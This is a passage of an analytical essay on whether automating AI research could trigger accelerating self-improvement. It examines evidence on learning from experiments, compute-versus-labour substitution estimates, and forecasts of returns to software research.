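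There is better evidence that old logs contain useful information. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, records from the same setting greatly improved a model's forecasts of new results. This counts against the claim, made by one of Forethought's interviewees, that analysing past experiments gives little guidance about what to do next. But the experiments didn't test people on the same forecasts, so we can't tell from them how much of this information human researchers already use.

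The same interviewee argued that noise limits how well anyone can choose experiments. But careful design can reduce noise. Some speedrun agents did this by using the same random seed for both scripts they were comparing. If the two scripts' errors then have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between the scripts has a quarter of the usual variance, so detecting the same gain takes a quarter as many runs.

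### Five researchers' estimates

Forethought's interviews asked researchers most directly how much room they have to improve. Forethought asked how much thirty fast-thinking copies of each colleague would speed up AI progress, and how much particular improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project. The pace column in this table uses the researcher's estimate for ten years of progress if they gave one.

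| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–2.5× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 2.5–3.3× | 2–5× | 2–5× | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 5–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

Multiplying each researcher's estimates for the three improvements gives a total speedup in experiments of about 1.6 times for Researcher 1, 1.3 to 1.4 times for Researcher 5 and 40 to 200 times for Researcher 3. The interviewees didn't claim that the gains multiply, and Researcher 3's overall estimate of 20 times suggests that they would partly overlap. Even so, people with similar jobs disagreed about the room for improvement by a factor of 30 or more.

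One interviewee's gut reaction was that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Others expected large gains from AI that could read the entire research literature or plan research as well as people do. The interviewees also differed on what counts as a bug. Under a broad definition, running a flawless experiment to answer a misguided question is a bug, and one researcher expected a significant gain from avoiding such bugs.

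Forethought didn't ask for separate figures on early stopping. It groups early stopping with constant monitoring and fewer bugs, and reports the same split between small and very large expected gains. The optimiser task of Pakhomov and colleagues can't show how close careful engineers are to the ideal, because it only measured how far agents fell short of a careful engineer.

Researcher 5 expected experiments to improve by less than half but overall progress to be at least five times faster. So someone can think people already run experiments well and still expect automation to speed up research, for instance through faster coding.

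A more basic reason these interviews are weak evidence about the ceiling is that the imaginary copies had the same skills as the people they replaced. The question was therefore mainly about what more and faster thinking would add, not better thinking. Forethought also found its interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

### How far thought can replace evidence

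Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that people learn far less from experiments than they could. In it, stars flicker in a pattern that sends humanity one bit per second, in frames of about 4.2 million bits, and people have roughly ten years to study each frame. From the first frame, they guess that it shows objects in an unfamiliar five-dimensional space. They work out laws of motion from the second and have to make a major correction after the third. They learn little from the fourth, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

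Returns per frame diminish quickly in the story, but only because people learn so much from the first three frames. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that the number of bits in the evidence limits what can be learned from it, but argues that this limit can still be far beyond anything people are used to.

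The arithmetic supports him on this. The 130 bits in the autoresearch agent's decisions would be enough to pick one explanation out of about 10³⁹, if every bit were relevant and someone could list the explanations.

titotal, a computational physicist, calls the passage about the apple wrong or at least misleading. One difficulty is easy to check. For an apple falling near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Newton's law is also much simpler to write down, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations would rank it first. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be under consideration, and not necessarily the favourite. But a researcher needs to know which idea is right, and for that the reasoner would need a better experiment.

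Machine-learning researchers, unlike physicists, already know the rules of the system they study. The code, data and random seed almost completely determine the result of a training run, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict the final loss and would learn almost nothing from the run. But calculating every step takes as much computing as the run itself. A training run is therefore partly a calculation that nobody can do in their head, and even a very intelligent researcher could do without it only by finding a shorter way to predict the result.

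Critics of Yudkowsky can reply that learned systems are too complex for such shortcuts. The laws of motion fit on a page, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on trillions of words of text. The instability in Marin's large training run is an example.

Yet shortcuts exist for some quantities, such as the final loss that Marin forecast from much smaller runs. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a language model that reads a program and predicts what it will print, including whether it will crash. A search agent then runs the program only if confidence in the prediction is too low. The predictions matched 62.8% of the real output, so the method is far from replacing experiments altogether, but skipping a run that would have crashed saves all the compute it would have used.

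Averages seem much easier to predict than details. Weather forecasters can't tell whether it will rain on a given day next July, but they know July will be warmer than January. Loss is also an average, so a more intelligent researcher could probably predict the results of many routine loss comparisons without running them. Sudden failures and new abilities at large scale would be harder to predict.

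### Do AI systems learn efficiently enough?

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns far more from each observation than people do. Today's systems appear to learn less from each observation than people do when they are trained. Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI has made little clear progress in sample efficiency, meaning how much data a learner needs to become competent. He attributes most recent gains to more and better data, including correct solutions that models find through reinforcement learning and examples written by human experts.

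Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but self-driving cars need vastly more.

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law gives the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

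L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here E is the floor, and the other two terms are the losses due to limited size and limited data. With the original estimates of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the size term is 0.82 times the data term when a developer divides compute optimally between size and data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss. It would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to 10, which is far less than 50,000.

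One objection is that people bring prior knowledge to new tasks. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. People then took over 20 minutes to finish it, up from under two. Much of their apparent learning speed had come from what they already knew. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to store the equivalent of a trained model. He adds that even after their initial training, models need huge amounts of data for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

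Readers raised other objections in the Dwarkesh Podcast's comments. One pointed out that people would do badly at predicting the next token, so loss is an unfair basis for comparison. Models may be more efficient than people at learning a language from material in a prompt. Another reader argued that a slightly lower loss could make a model much better at learning in later stages, which the scaling law doesn't describe. Both objections are reasonable, but they weaken the 50,000 figure more than they weaken Patel's observation that new skills still take a great deal of expert data.

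The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the focus on human-like learning, arguing that companies can make faster progress by building on what models already do well. Patel agreed that current methods are valuable but replied that AI would be far more powerful if it combined human-level learning with its other advantages.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested part of the argument by training small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, equivalent to efficiency gains of about 51% and 24% a year. The experiment covered only pretraining with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and Patel and Han think better recipes helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible. The experiment also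 measured savings in compute, not data, so it didn't directly measure how much sample efficiency improved.

If people can learn from so little data, much better learning methods must be possible, and researchers have a lot left to discover. But the gap between AI and people doesn't show how far people are from the best possible researcher. An AI that learns inefficiently may need many more experiments than a person does to develop good judgement, although it can share what it learns with every copy. Wang and colleagues' forecasting results are encouraging here, because a few hundred records were enough.

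### The case for each side

Competition is a good reason to think that human researchers are near the limit of what experiments can teach. Thousands of them are looking for cheaper ways to train models, and anyone who spots a useful pattern in published results has a strong incentive to use it, so easy gains shouldn't go unnoticed for long. The remaining gains may be so small relative to the noise that a genius would need about as many runs to confirm them as a competent engineer would.

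Greenblatt also describes machine learning as shallow compared with mathematics. Progress comes mostly from many small improvements and good intuition about details, and researchers can quickly explain even important ideas such as scaling laws. He expects this to help AI, because companies can train models on huge numbers of small research tasks. But the shallowness could equally mean that an exceptionally intelligent researcher would find little that a patient search would miss.

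On the other side, researchers have made several serious oversights that noise doesn't explain, such as the wrong advice about model size, the comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW and the long uncertainty over normalisation layers. They look more avoidable in hindsight than they were, because later researchers knew which question to ask.

Direct measurement also suggests some room to improve on human experts. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best model had a compute multiplier of 2.3, which implies that the best expert had not reached the limit on those problems. However, the estimate was imprecise and the problems were small.

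Given the history and this test, I think a gap of a few times is likely for well-defined problems. The only support so far for a factor of 100 is one interviewee's guesses, but no evidence rules it out.

### What would settle the question

If human researchers are near the limit of what experiments can teach, the compute multiplier in such tests should level off a little above the expert baseline as models improve. If it instead reached 30 on problems where one expert idea in ten works, better selection among the experts' ideas could explain at most a factor of 10. The models would also have to be proposing better ideas or learning more from each result.

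A company could test the value of unread results by giving a strong model its old logs and asking what the original team missed. New experiments would show which of the model's conclusions were right. The model must not have trained on later papers about the same methods, or it could remember the answers. For a fair comparison, a group of people should get the same logs and plenty of time.

Another test is how accurately models can forecast the results of experiments. If their accuracy approaches the limit set by random variation between runs, even for unfamiliar ideas, reasoning can replace many experiments. If it stops improving well short of that limit, many results are hard to get without running the code.

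Fast progress alone wouldn't settle whether human researchers are near the limit of what experiments can teach, because more compute or faster coding could also cause it. A single agent's plateau wouldn't settle it either, since that agent may be unable to find the remaining improvements.

### Other kinds of experiment

Researchers who have reached the limit of what one kind of experiment can teach may still learn more from another kind. An engineer who uses four yes-or-no tests to find one faulty setting among sixteen can't do better with tests of that kind, but an error message identifying the setting would provide all four bits of information at once. Similarly, researchers can record a full loss curve instead of a pass-or-fail score, or use a scaling ladder (a series of runs at increasing scale) instead of a single run.

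A field can also make progress by improving something its usual experiments don't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A team that tracked only pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3.

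There may also be a limit on what is left to discover, however well researchers learn. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, asks how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are close, even researchers who waste most of their experiments will soon run out of improvements. If they are far away, researchers who already learn as much as possible from each experiment could make progress for a long time, but only as fast as they could run the experiments.

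## How fixed computing power caps the speed of research

A company that automates its research can add cognitive labour much faster than it can add computing power for experiments. A standard economic formula for production with one growing input and one fixed input gives the maximum speed AI research could reach with unlimited labour and existing computers.

### A formula for labour and compute

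The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function combines the two inputs like this:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and 1% more compute raises the pace by about α% from today's levels. ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Many economists instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are poor substitutes.

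Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, that limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4. Research could then become at most four times as fast as today, however many AI researchers the company ran. The table uses equal weights throughout.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
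|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No cap |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows differ little at ten times the labour but greatly at a million times. The cap also depends on the weights. Lowering compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the cap for a ρ of −0.2 from 32 to 98.

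This limit is separate from waiting time, which would slow a chain of dependent experiments even if GPUs were free.

### When there is no cap

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α). Each tenfold increase in labour then multiplies the pace by the same factor, so the pace has no maximum.

Ryan Greenblatt has used this form with rough exponents of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. He guessed, partly from answers to poll questions, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. This gives the compute exponent, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and the labour exponent follows because the two sum to 1. With compute fixed, a thousand times the labour would make research about 63 times faster.

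However, a guess about how much research would slow with less compute can't rule out a cap on its speed. With a ρ of −1 and a compute weight of one sixth, the CES function also makes research 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, but unlimited labour makes research only six times faster.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

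Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from how companies respond to prices. Over the decade, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs multiplies its compute per employee by 10^σ, which is about 3 if σ is 0.5 and 100 if σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu therefore plotted the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of wages divided by compute prices, allowed for lasting differences between companies, and took the slope as σ.

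When compute was measured as total research compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes, and fixed compute would not cap the pace of research.

When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. A rough 95% range that allows for uncertainty in the data reaches 0.72, which would still cap the speed-up at about sixfold with equal weights.

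The same behaviour leads to opposite conclusions because the two versions use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply. Companies did not shift their budgets towards labour, which suggests that they could use cheap compute in place of labour. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies spent more on compute anyway, which suggests that they could not do without those experiments.

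Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions:

| Version | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the last row is an exception. Its σ of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a cap of about 325 with equal weights, although the error is large enough that there may be no cap.

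### How far to trust the estimates

The data are weakest on research compute, which the companies did not publish. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. They acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

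The assumed ratio of experiment compute to final training compute is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, but an error that changed over time would.

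The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Causation may also run both ways, since a company that finds a better way to use compute may raise both its wages and its compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu checked for this using local wage levels and got similar results.

They say it is not obvious which version is correct. In a post about the work, they leaned towards the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed σ if total compute were the right measure. They added that this reasoning is far from conclusive, since both versions could be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven other economists a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

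That paper proposes giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But answers about doubling would be of little use for estimating the cap. With equal weights, doubling labour makes research 1.41 times as fast if there is no cap and 1.33 times as fast if the cap is 2. Few managers could distinguish between those speeds, so the questions would need to cover much larger changes.

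### Can estimates from factories apply to AI research?

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, the debate relied on estimates from the rest of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a cap of nearly 6.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for economic estimates of ρ, which corresponds to caps of roughly 2 to 100. Davidson argues against applying these estimates to AI research, where he expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0.

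One of his objections is that economists often measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. As with the managers' survey, the curves nearly coincide over that range. Automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the CES formula at ratios so far from today's.

Estimates over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero. In 2003, the economist Charles Jones suggested that companies can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first but later invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. That is plausible for software and planning, but new ways of working may need testing on the same scarce GPUs.

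Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would become six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best in the company instead of the median one. That speedup alone would exceed the cap from the manufacturing estimate, but the figure is a guess from a very small sample.

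Davidson also finds the implied caps too low to believe. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold fairly implausible, because abundant labour could design better experiments, stop bad runs early and optimise every part of the software. Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

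Some researchers seem to accept that fixed computing power caps the speed of research. In Forethought's earlier interviews, five people guessed that 900 times the labour would make progress 2 to 20 times faster, and four of them guessed no more than 10. With equal weights on labour and compute, the full range implies a ρ between about −1 and −0.07. However, the guesses concern copies of existing staff and include delays that more compute would not remove.

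Davidson's last objection is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one has to avoid the compute limit. Progress might come from scaffolding, better data or small experiments, each with its own value of ρ. A company would move its effort to whichever used abundant labour best. This weakens the case for a single cap, but it doesn't show that any of them could produce much progress.

### Replies in the discussion

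In the online discussion of Davidson's note, one critic pointed out that the formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so if unlimited labour can't make up for scarce compute, the reverse must also hold. Yet experiment compute has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while labour has grown by three or four.

The formula fits this history badly. Suppose ρ is −0.4, the weights are equal today, and labour has grown by three and a half orders of magnitude. In 2012, 1% more labour would have raised the pace of research by only about 0.016%. Hiring another researcher would have been almost pointless, which is hard to believe. The formula also implies that companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they did not.

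Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simple version of the formula, but replied that it is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has stayed roughly level or fallen. By his rough estimate, effective labour has grown only about tenfold over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and less skilled recruits. A ρ of −0.4 would then mean that experiments had become scarcer relative to labour, but more labour still helped.

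The critic also described a company with OpenAI's computers whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If that company would progress ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better and faster staff to stop at exactly today's level. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against a low cap on near-frontier experiments. A defender of the cap would have to say that the slow company has more compute than it can use, while OpenAI has too little. This is possible, since researchers do complain about scarce compute today, but the slow company could still use its spare GPUs for automated searches.

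### Does better judgement count as labour or compute?

The formula doesn't specify how to count an AI researcher who chooses better experiments or learns more from their results. Let q be the useful output from each unit of compute, relative to today's. The formula becomes:

Y = [α(qK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With unlimited labour, the cap is now q × α^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.5 and the weights are equal, it is 4q.

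In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the leading model got the same results as the best human expert with 2.3 times less compute. The same result can be counted as more labour, in which case L rises and the cap stays at 4, or as more useful output from the same compute, in which case q rises to 2.3 and the cap rises to 9.2.

Some improvements clearly count as either labour or q. Writing the same script faster is labour, whereas stopping a hopeless run raises q because the freed GPU can do something useful. Choosing an experiment involves both, since an AI can use more labour to find one that gets more out of the GPUs. If extra thinking keeps raising q, the cap keeps rising until q reaches its limit.

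That limit depends on how close people are to the ceiling on learning. If the best possible researcher could cut compute use by a factor of 1.5, q could reach 1.5 and the cap in this example would be 6. With a factor of 100, the cap would be 400. A low ρ alone therefore doesn't prove that superhuman researchers would progress slowly.

Forecasting models differ in how they treat better research. In the AI Futures Model, research taste multiplies experiment throughput, so better taste raises the cap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead treats better work on a task as equivalent to more labour from the same chips. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, within a range of 0 to 0.83, measures how well one research task can replace another. It therefore doesn't imply the cap of about 3 that 0.61 would otherwise suggest with equal weights. The model gives no cap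 on experiments because it leaves out shortages of experiment compute.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* puts the most weight on judgement. It argues that a company short of compute has no reason to run AI researchers whose ideas are no better than those of its best people, because their experiments would only displace equally good ones. On this view, AI can have only a limited effect until it is better than the best human at predicting which experiments will work. The argument makes sense for proposing experiments, but it overlooks AI that writes code, catches bugs and stops bad runs, which can increase research output even if people still choose every idea.

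Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally skilled, so their data can't be used to decide how to count judgement. Their factor for extrapolating from small experiments works like q. If it stays constant, it doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But if AI systems become better than people at extrapolating, each company gains useful experiments without buying more GPUs.

### How cheaper experiments loosen the cap

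Software progress can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same hardware. Automated research would then increase both inputs in the formula, even with a fixed number of chips.

A company can use such a gain in two ways. Suppose it has 100 units of compute for experiments, its largest training run also uses 100 units, and a near-frontier experiment uses 1% of that. It can afford 100 near-frontier experiments. Its software then becomes twice as efficient:

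- If it spends another 100 units on a more capable model, a near-frontier experiment still costs 1 unit. The company can still afford only 100.
- If it keeps its largest model at the same capability, that model now costs 50 units to train and a near-frontier experiment costs 0.5. The company can afford 200.

In the first case, where useful experiments must grow along with the largest run, that growth cancels the gain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept this cancellation in their reading of the evidence, but consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this way. They describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed and list other ways around them, including better extrapolation, research that relies less on compute, and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments.

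Participants in the discussion of Whitfill and Wu's work suggested that a company could hold its largest model's capability fixed for a while, use the gains to run more experiments and more AI researchers, and train a much better model later. In the meantime, it would give up whatever a more capable model could have contributed to the research.

Efficiency gains would also lower the estimate of σ based on total compute. If better algorithms make research compute more productive, its effective price fell even faster than GPU prices did, so companies' purchases were a weaker response to a larger price change. Whitfill and Wu accepted this point in the discussion. A lower σ makes it more likely that fixed compute caps the speed of research at any given moment, even though efficiency gains loosen that cap over time.

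Efficiency may improve at different rates for research labour and for experiments. Experiments mostly involve training models, whereas the labour of AI researchers comes from running models that are already trained. A method that lets trained models run on a tenth of the computing power adds a great deal of labour but does little for most training experiments. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, the one that improves more slowly limits the speed of research.

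*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the CES formula describes how inputs combine into output in a single period, and leaves out how discoveries change later inputs. With a ρ of −0.5 and equal weights, a company with unlimited labour reaches a maximum of 4 times the original pace. If its discoveries double the number of useful experiments it can run, the maximum rises to 8 times. Progress accelerates only if discoveries raise that maximum faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find.

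## Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away

When AI systems do all of a company's research, better software gives the company more cognitive labour from the same chips, which it can use to find further improvements. But the systems tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the supply of labour grows faster than the work needed for each improvement.

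### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Suppose compute is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, so that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Because r is the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, software doubles once when cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are now doing that research, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

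2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and if r is 1.2, each takes 0.89 times as long. In this table, the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Doubling | Days if r = 0.7 | Total days | Days if r = 1.2 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 27 | 57 |
| 3 | 54 | 125 | 24 | 81 |
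| 4 | 73 | 198 | 21 | 102 |
| 5 | 98 | 296 | 19 | 121 |

With an r of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 275 days. That can't happen, because what software can do on a given chip is limited, so r must eventually fall. Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. With an r of 0.7, software improves 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson, who use this test in a 2025 report for Forethought, consider that roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware together.

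### Slow learning and fading learning

If each experiment yields half as much information as expected, every doubling takes twice as long. But with an r of 1.2, each doubling still takes 11% less time than the one before, so progress still accelerates, though more slowly.

If each experiment yields 20% less learning every time software doubles, on top of any decline that r already includes, each doubling takes 0.89 ÷ 0.8 = 1.11 times as long as the last. Progress then slows down, as if r were 0.87. A drop of 11% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. In this calculation, a rate of learning that keeps falling can prevent acceleration, whereas a low but steady rate only delays it. Any cap that fixed compute puts on the speed of research would be an additional limit.

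### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median efficiency gain of 28% a year. They estimate that the number of programmers and computer science graduates grows about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4 (28 ÷ 7). The other figures in this table are Epoch AI's estimates, which Eth and Davidson also use.

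| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch AI's five fields, but even there the 90% range for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1.

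Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates by judgement. The estimates mostly count savings in training compute, so they leave out gains from better scaffolding, faster thinking and entirely new abilities. Allowing for these gives an r of about 1 to 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and find methods that work only at new scales. For a company with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to about 0.5 to 2. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes 0.71 times as long.

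### Ho and Whitfill's criticism

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the data are too weak to show whether r is above 1. Research on language models can be measured by counting papers on language processing, but this misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past layers, drew heavily on work in image recognition. Counting staff and computing power at AI companies misses academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would raise the estimate of r. The data on results are also thin, because researchers have only an average rate of software progress and must assume that it stayed constant.

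Ho and Whitfill estimated r for OpenAI, where computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because it takes about two thirds of research spending. This puts r just below 1 when both compute and labour grow. If compute is fixed, only labour's one-third weight counts, and r falls to about 0.3. The same correction puts all their other estimates below 1 as well.

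That is a much larger reduction than Eth and Davidson's, and its size depends on the weights. With Greenblatt's guess of 0.6 for labour, any estimate of r above about 1.7 would stay above 1 after the correction. Ho and Whitfill also point out that these models mostly describe having more AI researchers rather than smarter ones. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is worth, so accounting for such gains could raise or lower r.

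They propose experiments to replace some of these assumptions:

- Researchers could vary training data and algorithms separately, to find out how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han's comparison of yearly methods and data did this with small models.
- A company could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful methods each team finds.
- Researchers could test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones.

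Testing at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading training run, so only a few companies could do it. Even with good data, the basic equation may be unreliable. Taken literally, it implies that an infinite number of researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply that effort by thousands.

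### How long an acceleration could last

In another Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after full automation. Their simulation starts with the 900-fold increase in cognitive labour from Forethought's interviews with five researchers, and compute stays fixed. They draw three main inputs at random from these ranges:

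| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Further efficiency gain before software reaches its limit | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times |

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based partly on the guesses from those interviews. The distance to the limit is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about 10⁴ times more efficient before it matches human learning, then guess how far AI could go beyond that.

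They lower r by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches 0 at the limit. An r that starts at 1.2 therefore falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If the limit is a factor of 10¹⁰ away, or about 33 doublings, the acceleration ends after five or six doublings. An r that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for 72% of the doublings. So most of the improvement in a typical run comes after doublings have started to take longer, and progress is fast mainly because of the initial speed-up.

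The simulation also allows for duplicated effort, which weakens both acceleration and slowdown. If twice the AI labour makes research only 23% faster, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.09 times as long when r is 0.7.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten years into one. They put the chances of the same progress within four months at 40% and 10%. Learning less per experiment could affect any of the three inputs to these estimates. It could shrink the initial speed-up, which would delay progress; put r below 1 at the start, which would prevent acceleration; or bring the limit nearer, which would end acceleration sooner.

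The authors have little confidence in the specific numbers. Holding compute fixed makes the forecast conservative, since companies will probably keep buying chips. But the simulation also assumes that labour can replace experiments without limit. If near-frontier experiments are as hard to replace as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, the largest speed-ups in the range are impossible.

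### When the next improvements are within reach

We can't tell from a single value of r whether AI can find the remaining improvements. Cunningham and Shetty add a feedback loop to their apple-picking model, so that the improvements agents find extend the next generation's reach.

They suggest measuring reach by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Progress without human help then speeds up if each doubling of the time horizon produces enough improvements to more than double the time horizon of the next generation.

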